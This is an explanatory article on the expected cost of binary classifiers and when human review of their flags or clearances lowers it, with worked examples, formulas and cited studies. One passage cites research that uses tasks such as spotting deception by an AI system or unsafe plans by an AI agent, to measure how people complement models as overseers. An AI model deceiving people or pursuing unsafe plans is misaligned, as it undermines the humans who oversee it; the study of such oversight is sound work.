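# When human review lowers the expected cost of a binary classifier

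## What does a yes-or-no decision system cost when it errs?

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, positive and negative. Examples include a spam filter, a blood test for a disease, and a program that looks for fraud among card payments. By convention, the positive class is the one somebody is looking for. In many organisations, a person reviews the classifier's output before anyone acts on it and may confirm or reverse it, which changes how often the final decision is wrong in each direction. Whether this review is worthwhile depends on what the wrong decisions cost, so we begin with the cost of the classifier on its own.

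### Four outcomes and two rates

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, often an estimate of the probability that the case is positive, and give the positive label to cases that score at or above a threshold. Whoever runs the system can move the threshold, and Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, treat it as the means of trading one kind of error against the other. A lower threshold gives the positive label to more of the truly positive cases but also to more of the negative ones.

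Call the cases that the classifier labels positive *flagged*, and the rest *cleared*. A flagged case is either a true positive or a false positive (a false alarm). A cleared case is either a true negative or a false negative (a miss). Three proportions fix how often each outcome occurs:

- Prevalence (π) is the share of all cases that are truly positive.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and computer scientists often call it recall.
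- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier flags. One minus this rate is the specificity.

The two rates have different denominators. An FPR of 5% means that the classifier flags 5% of the negatives, not that 5% of its flags are false.

Suppose a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 screens 10,000 cases with a prevalence of 2%. The cases could be insurance claims, with the fraudulent ones as positives. The classifier flags 180 of the 200 positives and 490 of the 9,800 negatives.

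| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 180 true positives | 20 misses | 200 |
| Truly negative | 490 false positives | 9,310 true negatives | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

### Why most of the flags are wrong

The classifier catches nine positives in ten and leaves 95% of the negatives alone, yet only 180 of its 670 flags are correct, or about 27%. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), also known as precision. Bayes' rule gives it from the three proportions:

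PPV = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR] = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) ≈ 0.27

The false positive rate is small, but it applies to a group 49 times as large as the positives. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a given case is positive are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR, which is 18 here, giving odds of 18 to 49, or a probability of 27%. A flag is therefore strong evidence, raising the probability from 2% to 27%, but it is not strong enough to make a rare condition likely. A clearance is much more reliable, because only 20 of the 9,330 cleared cases, about 0.2%, are positive.

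If TPR and FPR stay where they are and only the prevalence moves, the predictive value moves a long way:

| Prevalence | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 15% | 27% | 49% | 67% | 95% |

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, ran the same exercise with a classifier whose TPR is eight times its FPR. Its precision fell from 0.889 at a prevalence of one half to 0.008 at one in a thousand. Of the 22 common performance measures they examined, eleven change when only prevalence changes, including precision and accuracy. The other eleven, including TPR and FPR, do not. A precision figure from a test set in which half the cases are positive is therefore nearly useless for predicting precision in a setting where one case in fifty is positive.

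### Putting a price on the errors

None of this settles whether 490 false alarms are too many. That depends on what a false alarm costs compared with a miss. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false positive, in any common unit. The unit need not be money: Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also allows wasted time or the severity of an illness. Misses make up a share π(1 − TPR) of all cases and false positives a share (1 − π)FPR, so the average cost per case is

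Expected cost = π(1 − TPR)·C_FN + (1 − π)·FPR·C_FP

Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* uses this formula to compare classifiers. Ferrer's *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) extends it to any number of classes and notes that, because prevalence is a separate factor, an analyst can measure the two rates on a test set with any mix of cases and then put in the prevalence in actual use.

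Only the ratio of the two costs matters when comparing systems, because multiplying both by the same number just changes the unit. We can therefore set C_FP to 1 and write *r* for the cost ratio, C_FN/C_FP. Finding *r* for a real system is a separate and harder problem. The running example then has an expected cost of 0.02 × 0.10 × r + 0.98 × 0.05, or 0.002r + 0.049.

A cost like that means little without a baseline, and two rules provide one without a classifier. Labelling every case negative misses every positive and costs 0.02*r* per case. Labelling every case positive raises a false alarm on every negative and costs 0.98 per case, whatever *r* is.

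| Cost ratio r | Classifier | Everything negative | Everything positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.200 | 0.980 |
| 50 | 0.149 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

When a miss and a false alarm cost the same, using the classifier costs about two and a half times as much as flagging nobody, because it prevents 180 misses but adds 490 false alarms. The two options break even when a miss costs 490/180, or about 2.7, times as much as a false alarm. Compared with flagging everybody, the classifier avoids 9,310 false alarms but adds 20 misses, so flagging everybody costs less once a miss costs more than about 466 times as much as a false alarm. Between those two ratios, the classifier costs less than either constant rule. At r = 10, it costs about a third as much as flagging nobody, which is the better of the two.

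Ferrer includes this comparison in the measure itself by dividing the system's expected cost by that of the better constant rule. A result above 1 means that the user would do better without the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) scores speaker recognition systems the same way. In its 2024 evaluation plan, NIST (2024) sets the costs of a miss and a false alarm equal and assumes that the target speaker is present in either 1% or 0.5% of trials. At 1%, the normalised cost is the miss rate plus 99 times the false alarm rate. A system with the rates of the running example would score 5.05, about five times the cost of rejecting every voice. Its FPR of 5% is far too high when positives are that rare and misses cost no more than false alarms.

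The formula counts only the cost of errors, but correct decisions also have costs and benefits. Catching a fraud may recover money, and treating a sick patient has its own expense. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) accounts for these by defining the cost of a miss as the cost of clearing a positive case minus the cost of flagging it. Likewise, the cost of a false positive is the cost of flagging a negative case minus the cost of clearing it. Benefits count as negative costs. If a missed fraud loses $500 and a caught one brings in $100, then C_FN is 500 − (−100), or $600. The subtraction leaves out the cost that even a perfect classifier would incur, which is the same for every system that handles the same cases. Expected utility is the negative of expected cost, so the system with the lowest expected cost has the highest expected utility.

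This bookkeeping is easy to get wrong, and Elkan gives an example. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objects that the entries do not share a baseline, since a repaid loan earns the bank 1 while a refusal leaves its cash unchanged. Suppose one bank has one applicant for each of the four outcomes in the table, and another makes four loans to people who repay. Their gains differ by 8, but the table gives a difference of 6. The objection is right about the banks' gains but matters less for choosing between classifiers, because with a consistent baseline the two errors still cost 5 and 1 more than the correct decisions. The missing 2 is the difference in what a perfect lender would have earned from the two sets of applicants. Error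 costs of this kind can therefore rank systems on the same cases, but they do not measure total profit across different populations.

### Why accuracy can rank systems wrongly

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It equals one minus the expected cost when both errors cost 1, so ranking systems by accuracy means setting r = 1. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to analyze 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. They found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, where more than half of the papers on binary classifiers used it. Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, is surprised that machine learning researchers so rarely use expected cost in its general form, since accuracy is only a special case of it.

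The classifier in the running example has an accuracy of 94.9%, which is lower than the 98% achieved by labelling everything negative. Provost and Fawcett describe a more extreme case, in which negatives outnumber positives by 999 to 1 and the same rule is right 99.9% of the time.

Accuracy can mislead when one kind of error costs more than the other. Lombardo and colleagues consider 100 cases, 20 of them positive, where a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Labelling everything negative gives 80% accuracy, but the 20 misses cost 180, counting each false alarm as 1. A classifier with 5 misses and 30 false alarms has only 65% accuracy, but its errors cost 75. Lombardo and colleagues attribute the problem to the unequal costs rather than to the class imbalance, which is usually blamed, and the arithmetic supports them. The rarity of positives makes it easy to reach high accuracy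 by labelling everything negative, but with equal costs that rule would also cost less here, as it does in the first row of the cost table above.

Accuracy can also favor the costlier of two classifiers when both detect some positives. Suppose a rival classifier for the same 10,000 cases has a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.01. It makes 80 misses and 98 false alarms, for an accuracy of 98.2%, which beats both the original classifier and the all-negative rule. But at r = 10, its errors cost 898 in total, against 690 for the original. The rival has the lower total cost only when a miss costs less than about 6.5 times as much as a false alarm.

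### When to act on a probability

If the score is a trustworthy probability, the costs also determine where the threshold should go. The word for trustworthy in this sense is *calibrated*: among the cases with a score of 0.3, 30% are truly positive. Take a case that is positive with probability *p*. Flagging it costs (1 − p)·C_FP on average, because it may be negative, and clearing it costs p·C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

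(1 − p)·C_FP < p·C_FN, that is, when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1 / (1 + r)

The threshold is 50% at r = 1, about 9% at r = 10, and just under 2% at r = 50. Acting on a case that is probably negative can therefore be rational. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

The rule also explains the pattern in the cost table. For someone who sees the label but not the score, a flagged case has a 27% probability of being positive. This is below the 50% needed at r = 1, so the flags are not worth acting on, but well above the 9% needed at r = 10. At r = 50 the threshold is slightly below the prevalence, so flagging everyone costs slightly less than flagging no one.

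We can also use the rule in reverse, to infer a cost ratio from the threshold people choose. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) does this for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, and a common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery when the probability is at least 10%. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, which implies that the benefit of a needed operation is nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to values of *r* from 19 down to 1.5.

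The threshold does not depend on prevalence, but *p* does, so a score calibrated at one prevalence will be off at another. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, observe that developers often train medical models on samples with a more even mix of classes than clinics see. If positive cases look the same in both settings, and negative cases do too, Bayes' rule can correct the score. Suppose a model trained on a sample that is half positive gives a case a score of 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At a prevalence of 2%, those odds shrink by a factor of 49, and the probability is about 3%. With r = 10, the raw score is high enough to flag the case, but the corrected score is not.

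The rule works as long as cases scoring above the threshold have true probabilities above it and cases scoring below have true probabilities below it, even if the scores are otherwise miscalibrated. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. A model that gave every case in the running example a probability of 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but the rule could then only flag all 10,000 cases or none.

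## How does a human reviewer change the true and false positive rates?

When a person can confirm or reverse the classifier's labels, the cost formula should use the true and false positive rates of the final decision. These are the post-review rates, TPR′ and FPR′. They depend on the classifier's own rates and on how often the reviewer reverses true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

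### Four reviewer rates

Four proportions describe the reviewer:

- The confirmation rates are the shares of reviewed flagged cases that the reviewer leaves positive, among truly positive cases (a1) and truly negative cases (a0).
- The reversal rates are the shares of reviewed cleared cases that the reviewer changes to positive, among truly positive cases (b1) and truly negative cases (b0).

A good reviewer has high values of a1 and b1 and low values of a0 and b0.

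A truly positive case can end up with a positive label in two ways. Either the classifier flags it and the reviewer confirms the flag, which happens to a share TPR·a1 of the positives, or the classifier clears it and the reviewer reverses the clearance, which happens to a share (1 − TPR)·b1. No case takes both routes, so the shares add up. The same reasoning applies to the negatives:

TPR′ = TPR·a1 + (1 − TPR)·b1

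FPR′ = FPR·a0 + (1 − FPR)·b0

These formulas hold however the reviewer reaches a decision, because each reviewer rate is conditional on the classifier's label. The reviewer rates reflect the reviewer's authority as well as their judgement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the power to change the outcome among its conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer who notices every error but cannot override the system has a1 = a0 = 1 and b1 = b0 = 0, so the true and false positive rates do not change.

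Subtracting the original rates gives the changes:

TPR′ − TPR = (1 − TPR)·b1 − TPR·(1 − a1)

FPR′ − FPR = (1 − FPR)·b0 − FPR·(1 − a0)

The change in each rate is the share of cases that the reviewer changes from negative to positive, minus the share changed from positive to negative. The cases the reviewer sees determine which of these changes are possible.

### Flagged cases, cleared cases or all of them

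If the reviewer sees only flagged cases, cleared cases stay negative, so b1 and b0 are zero and the formulas simplify to TPR′ = TPR·a1 and FPR′ = FPR·a0. The reviewer can remove flags but not add any, so neither rate can rise. Medical statisticians call this rule "believe the negative", because one negative result makes the final result negative. Its main weakness, according to Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, is that a case the first test misses never reaches the second.

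In the running example, suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags (a1 = 0.9) and 20% of the false ones (a0 = 0.2). Of the 180 true positives, 162 remain, so TPR′ is 0.81. Of the 490 false positives, 98 remain, so FPR′ is 0.01. Review has removed 392 false positives and lost 18 true positives. Whether this lowers the expected cost depends on the prevalence and the cost ratio, but the share of flags that are correct rises from 27% to 62% (162 of 260). A lower false positive rate does not by itself show that the reviewer has any skill, because discarding half of the flags at random would halve both rates. The flags become more reliable only if a1 is greater than a0. Here a1 is 4.5 times a0, so review multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 4.5.

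If the reviewer sees only cleared cases, every flag stands, so a1 and a0 both equal 1. The reviewer can add positives but not remove any, so both rates can only rise or stay the same. This is the "believe the positive" rule. If the reviewer reverses half of the misses (b1 = 0.50) and 1% of the true negatives (b0 = 0.01), the review finds 10 of the 20 misses but adds 93 false positives, because the 9,310 true negatives far outnumber the misses. TPR′ is 0.95 and FPR′ is about 0.06.

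With the same four reviewer rates, the layouts compare as follows:

| Layout | Cases reviewed | True positives | False positives | TPR′ | FPR′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 180 | 490 | 0.90 | 0.050 |
| Flagged only | 670 | 162 | 98 | 0.81 | 0.010 |
| Cleared only | 9,330 | 190 | 583 | 0.95 | 0.060 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 172 | 191 | 0.86 | 0.020 |

Reviewing only positives creates a very different workload from reviewing only negatives. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the share of people who need a second test under each rule. In this example, it is 6.7% when only positives are retested and 93.3% when only negatives are. An organisation can also send reviewers only an uncertain middle band of scores, which includes some flagged cases and some cleared ones.

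Reviewing all cases can raise or lower either rate. The classifier in the example produces nine true positives for every miss, so full review raises the TPR only if the reviewer reverses misses at more than nine times the rate at which they overturn correct flags. The reviewer here reverses 50% of the misses and overturns 10% of the correct flags, so the TPR falls. If they overturned only 4% of the correct flags, the TPR would rise to 0.914. The classifier also produces 19 true negatives for every false positive, so a reviewer who removes 80% of the false positives would still raise the FPR by wrongly reversing more than about 4.2% of the true negatives.

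An experiment with heart sounds shows that human review of every case can raise or lower accuracy. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The experimenters raised the system's error rate over four blocks of ten recordings. In the first block, the system was right about nine recordings and gave one false positive, but the participants were right only 81% of the time. They must have gone against the system on about 9.5% of the recordings it had right if none of them corrected its error, and on about 21% if all of them did. The system had missed no abnormal sounds in that block, so review could not have raised its TPR. In the other three blocks, where the system was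 right 60%, 50% and 0% of the time, the participants were more accurate than it was.

### Why the reviewer's own error rates cannot be multiplied in

Estimating a1, a0, b1 and b0 requires data on how the reviewer handles each kind of case. Testing the reviewer alone on a representative sample and multiplying the resulting rates by the classifier's is a shortcut that assumes the two sets of results are *conditionally independent*. Böttcher and colleagues use formulas of this kind for two medical tests, where the assumption means that among people who have the disease, and likewise among those who do not, the result of one test gives no information about the result of the other. They write that the assumption is common because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers do not usually report dependencies, but that real test results may be correlated.

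Multiplying the classifier's FPR by the reviewer's can underestimate the false positives left after flagged-only review, because the reviewer may err more often on the negatives that the classifier flagged. Suppose a reviewer who worked through all 10,000 cases without the classifier would give a positive label to 5% of the 9,800 negatives, or 490 of them. The reviewer might make 98 of these mistakes on the 490 negatives that the classifier flagged and the other 392 on the 9,310 that it cleared. The reviewer would then confirm 20% of the false flags, leaving 98 false positives. Multiplying the two rates gives an FPR′ of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, which is about 25 false positives, a quarter of the actual number.

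Mistakes tend to cluster in this way because the cases the classifier gets wrong are often hard for people too. An honest insurance claim with a missing receipt and an unusually large sum looks suspicious to anyone who works from the same file. Even weak clustering matters when errors are rare. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, accounts for dependence by adding a covariance to the product of the two rates. In the running example, the product is 0.0025, so the covariance must be 0.0075 to give an FPR′ of 0.01. This corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.16 between the classifier's mistakes and the reviewer's on negative cases.

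Fanshawe and colleagues provide a real example, although both of its tests are laboratory tests. They analyzed data on 1,309 patients with symptoms who had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The second test was positive for 111 of the 1,299 patients without cancer, or 8.5%, but for 63 of the 129 whom the first test had wrongly flagged, or 49%. Multiplying the two false positive rates, which assumes independent errors, predicts that retesting the flagged patients would leave 11 false positives, far below the actual 63. Retesting the cleared patients would add 48 false positives, about half as many as independence predicts, and would not find the one cancer that the first test missed. Two runs of the same test probably share more causes of error than a classifier and a person do, and ten cancers are too few to estimate the TPR reliably.

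Dependence can help as well as harm. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how, among people who have the disease, positive dependence makes the second test more sensitive for those the first test flagged and less sensitive for those it cleared. In flagged-only review, positive dependence therefore preserves more true positives but also more false positives. In cleared-only review, the reviewer finds fewer of the classifier's misses but also adds fewer false positives.

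People and current AI models share many mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human judgements on 3,957 questions from tasks such as spotting deception by an AI system or unsafe plans by an AI agent. They chose tasks that both people and models often get wrong. The plurality vote of three people who did not see the model's answer was right on 62.5% of all questions, but on only 36.7% of those that Claude Sonnet got wrong. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so a person still added more new information than a second model did. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found positive correlations between the errors of people and language models in forecasting. Prompting the models to make different errors turned the correlation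 negative in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, found that untrained people checking face matches more often accepted a false match when the algorithm had rated the two faces as more alike.

A reviewer who sees the classifier's label has a further reason to treat flagged and cleared cases differently, even if the reviewer and the classifier would make unrelated mistakes when working independently. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that such a reviewer does best with two thresholds, one for each label. In the running example with r = 10, a positive label is worthwhile when the odds that the case is positive exceed 1 to 10. Before the reviewer adds their own evidence, those odds are 180 to 490 for a flagged case, so the reviewer should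 overturn the flag only if that evidence favours a negative by more than about 3.7 to 1. The odds for a cleared case are 20 to 9,310, so reversing it takes evidence that favours a positive by more than about 47 to 1. A careful reviewer will therefore leave most clearances in place, including some that are wrong.

Help from a model can also increase the overlap between its errors and the reviewer's. In one condition that Shi and colleagues tested, Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Human accuracy was 64.5% with this help and 62.5% without it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when working alone, human accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without it, so the people with help were less useful as a check on Gemini. The comparison is observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

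### Scoring the reviewer on the classifier's errors

So far, the reviewer's task has been to sort positive cases from negative ones. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) instead treat the task as detecting errors in the system's output. They use signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well an observer tells a signal (here, an error) from background noise. The reviewer does well by overturning wrong outputs and leaving correct ones alone. Langer and colleagues separate the reviewer's *sensitivity* (how well they can detect errors) from their *response bias* (how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive).

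On flagged cases, the reviewer corrects a share 1 − a0 of the false flags and wrongly overturns a share 1 − a1 of the correct flags. On cleared cases, the reviewer corrects a share b1 of the misses and wrongly overturns a share b0 of the correct clearances. In the example, the reviewer corrects 80% of the false flags and 50% of the misses, but wrongly overturns 10% of the correct flags and 1% of the correct clearances.

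The usual measure of sensitivity is the index d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which shows how well a detector separates two classes wherever it sets its threshold. The usual measure of response bias is the criterion, *c*. If H is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and F the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(H) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share H of the area to its left. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell errors from correct outputs, and a higher *c* means they need more evidence before overturning an output. Both interpretations assume that the reviewer's evidence follows normal curves of equal width for errors and for correct outputs.

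| | Errors corrected (H) | Correct outputs overturned (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 392 of 490 (80%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Cleared cases | 10 of 20 (50%) | 93 of 9,310 (1%) | 2.33 | 1.16 |

The reviewer corrects 80% of the errors among flagged cases but only 50% among cleared ones. Their d′ values are similar for both groups, so they seem about equally good at detecting both kinds of error. The gap seems to arise because they demand much stronger evidence before overturning a clearance, as they should under the two-threshold policy.

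Scoring a reviewer by errors is misleading if it combines the two groups. Over all 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 402 of the classifier's 510 errors (79%) and overturns only 1.2% of its correct outputs. Yet full review by this person lowers the TPR from 0.90 to 0.86. The combined figures don't show this drop because 96% of the classifier's errors are false positives, so misses barely affect the score, though they may cost far more. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats error detection as a less demanding goal than "synergy", where people also leave good outputs alone and the person and system together perform better than either alone.

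People may also respond differently to errors in different directions. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with each answer marked right or wrong and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was three points too low or three points too high, and teachers were told at random that it came from a colleague or an AI system. When it was too low, teachers who thought an AI had proposed it gave grades 22% further from the fair one than teachers who thought a colleague had. When it was too high, the supposed source made no significant difference. This result is a reason to measure a reviewer separately on flagged and cleared cases, although grades on a ten-point scale are not binary labels.

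### What override and agreement rates leave out

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers change the classifier's output, because the count does not require knowing the truth about any case. Among flagged cases, this override rate is

PPV·(1 − a1) + (1 − PPV)·(1 − a0)

where PPV is the share of flags that are correct. The override rate is one number that depends on two unknown reviewer rates, so very different reviewers can produce the same figure. The reviewer in the example overturns 410 of 670 flags, or 61%. Here are three ways of overturning 410 flags:

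| Reviewer | True positives lost | False positives removed | TPR′ | FPR′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 18 | 392 | 0.81 | 0.010 |
| One who picks flags at random | 110 | 300 | 0.35 | 0.019 |
| The worst possible | 180 | 230 | 0.00 | 0.027 |

The agreement rate is one minus the override rate, or 39% for all three, so it is no more informative.

The override rate can change even when the reviewer does not. If the prevalence rises from 2% to 50% while a1 and a0 stay fixed, the classifier flags 4,500 true positives and 250 false ones, and the reviewer overturns 450 and 200 of them, respectively. The override rate falls from 61% to 14%, and the share of overrides that are correct falls from 96% to 31%. Someone who saw only the lower override rate might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become too trusting.

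Experiments show that overriding behaviour can change without any gain in accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used language models as the overseers and varied how much detail they saw about how the work had been done. The models caught 99% to 100% of the errors at every level of detail, but they rejected more of the correct work when they saw more detail, by 21 percentage points in one condition. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a shift toward acceptance instead. They asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who received the system's recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people who worked alone, but neither their accuracy nor their d′ differed significantly. Benk and Miller argue that measures of accuracy and agreement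 do not detect such shifts, which change the balance between false positives and false negatives.

How much a reviewer should defer to an AI depends on how accurate each of them is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who have to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Accepting more advice improves the results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the person is more accurate, so frequent overriding is not in itself a sign of diligence. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that the European Union's AI Act may encourage providers to design systems whose overseers correct too much, harming the organisation that uses the system and the people it judges. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

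Reviewers can override a model often and make its results less accurate. In the data from Shi and colleagues, replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the unaided human groups' answers would have changed at least 28% of them. The change would have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of the questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.5%, lowering accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%.

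## At what prevalence and cost ratio does review lower expected cost?

Review lowers expected cost when the errors it prevents cost more than the errors it adds and the reviewer's time together. To turn this into a formula, write the classifier's expected cost once with its own rates and once with the post-review rates, then add the review price *k* for each reviewed case to the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives

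Gain = π·C_FN·(TPR′ − TPR) − (1 − π)·C_FP·(FPR′ − FPR) − k × share reviewed

The first term is the value of the extra positives that the system catches, and it is negative if the reviewer rejects more true positives than they add. The second is the cost of any extra false positives, which becomes a saving if the FPR falls. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) derives the same two terms for the cost difference between any two classifiers. The result applies here because the classifier and reviewer together act as a second classifier that costs more to run.

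The reviewer in the running example sees only the flags. Over 10,000 cases, they remove 392 false positives and lose 18 true positives. If a false positive costs 1 and a miss costs 10, this saves 392 and adds 180, a gain of 212 before paying the reviewer. If each review costs a tenth as much as a false positive (k = 0.1), the 670 reviews cost 67, so the net gain is 145 and the total cost falls from 690 to 545.

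The signs of the two rate changes determine how much else an organisation needs to know:

| Effect of review | When free review lowers expected cost |
|---|---|
| TPR rises, FPR falls | Always |
| TPR falls, FPR rises | Never |
| Both fall | When r is below a break-even value |
| Both rise | When r is above a break-even value |

When review is free, prevalence and the cost ratio matter only in the last two rows. They also matter in the first row if review has a cost. For example, if the reviewer sees all 10,000 cases and overturns only 4% of the correct flags instead of 10%, both rates improve, with about 3 more true positives and 299 fewer false positives. But at k = 0.1 the reviews cost as much as 1,000 false positives, so review lowers expected cost only if a miss costs more than about 250 times as much as a false positive.

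### Rare positives favour checking flags

Flagged-only review usually lowers both rates. Setting the gain to zero with k = 0 gives the break-even cost ratio:

r = [(1 − π)/π] × (FPR − FPR′)/(TPR − TPR′)

Review pays below this value. The first factor is the odds against a case being positive, and the second compares the two rate changes. In the example the second factor is 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44, at every prevalence. The odds do the rest:

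| Prevalence | False positives removed per 10,000 cases | True positives lost | Review pays below r = (free) | Review pays below r = (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 399 | 1.8 | 222 | 193 |
| 2% | 392 | 18 | 21.8 | 18 |
| 10% | 360 | 90 | 4 | 2.5 |

When positives are rare, almost every flag is false, so the reviewer can remove hundreds of false positives and has very few true positives to lose. At a prevalence of 10%, two-thirds of the flags are correct, and the same reviewer, with the same error rates, wrongly rejects 90 true positives. The table assumes that the reviewer's error rates stay fixed as prevalence changes, which may not hold for real reviewers.

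An organisation that knows its cost ratio can instead solve for the highest prevalence at which checking flags lowers expected cost. At r = 10, this is about 4.3% if review is free and 3.4% if k = 0.1. The highest review price worth paying is the saving in error costs divided by the share of cases reviewed. At 2% prevalence and r = 10, this is 212/670, or about a third of the cost of a false positive.

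Laboratories use the same arrangement when they retest positive samples. *One or two serological assay testing strategy*, a study of hepatitis tests, models a first test with 90% specificity followed by a second with 99%. At prevalences under 1%, the second test cuts false positives from 1,000 to 10. Tests with independent errors would produce that hundredfold drop, but real tests that share causes of error would achieve less.

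*Clinical Utility of Multicancer Detection in Symptomatic Patients* presents the opposite case. It examines whether the Galleri blood test could spare some patients with possible cancer symptoms a referral. Here the symptoms are the flag and the blood test is the review. In the lung pathway of the SYMPLIFY study, the test had practically no chance of being useful, because cancer was common there and doctors investigate even when the risk is low. A check that can only remove flags is less likely to lower expected cost when prevalence and the cost ratio are high.

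### Costly misses favour checking clearances

Cleared-only review raises both the true positive and false positive rates, so the inequality reverses and review lowers expected cost above the break-even ratio. At 2% prevalence, the reviewer finds 10 of the 20 misses and adds 93 false positives. If review is free, it therefore lowers expected cost when a miss costs more than about 9.3 times as much as a false positive. At k = 0.1, the 9,330 reviews, nearly all of correctly cleared cases, add a cost equal to 933 false positives and raise the break-even ratio to about 103.

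Reviewing only the cases the classifier clears is more worthwhile when misses are costly, because its only benefit is catching misses, while the harm from added false positives and reviewing time doesn't depend on the cost of a miss. It is less worthwhile at low prevalence, because reviewers check almost as many cleared cases to find fewer misses. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the break-even cost ratio is about 95 if review is free and over 1,000 at k = 0.1. At 10%, the two figures are 1.7 and 19.

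For the repeated stool test described earlier, Fanshawe and colleagues suggest that wanting to avoid missed cancers favours acting on either positive result. They estimate one fewer missed cancer per 2,250 patients, assuming a moderate correlation between the tests. Combined with the added false positives in their data, this estimate implies roughly 80 more false positives for each extra cancer found. Before counting the cost of the repeat tests, the repeat is therefore worthwhile only if a missed cancer is at least about 80 times as bad as a false positive, a threshold that depends on the assumed correlation.

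Full review checks both flags and clearances, and its gain is the sum of the gains from checking each if the reviewer's rates are the same. In the running example, when review is free, checking flags lowers expected cost if r is below 21.8, and checking clearances lowers it if r is above 9.3. Full review therefore has the lowest expected cost between those values. At k = 0.1, checking flags lowers expected cost only if r is below 18, and checking clearances only if r is above 103. Between 18 and 103, the classifier has the lowest expected cost without review.

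Full review can have a positive total gain even when reviewing one of the two groups raises expected cost. When review is free, full review has a positive gain up to r = 37, but above r = 21.8 the organisation would do better to review only the clearances. At k = 0.1, full review by this reviewer never lowers expected cost at 2% prevalence, because it costs 1,000 per 10,000 cases and removes only 299 false positives, while also losing true positives.

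### Accuracy and the price of review

A simpler test is whether the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the cases the reviewer sees. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that review raises overall accuracy exactly when this is true. But the test can give the wrong answer about cost. In the running example, the reviewer is right on 83% of flagged cases and the classifier on 27%, yet checking flags raises the expected cost when r is above 21.8. On cleared cases, the reviewer is right 98.9% of the time and the classifier 99.8%, yet free review lowers the expected cost when r is above 9.3.

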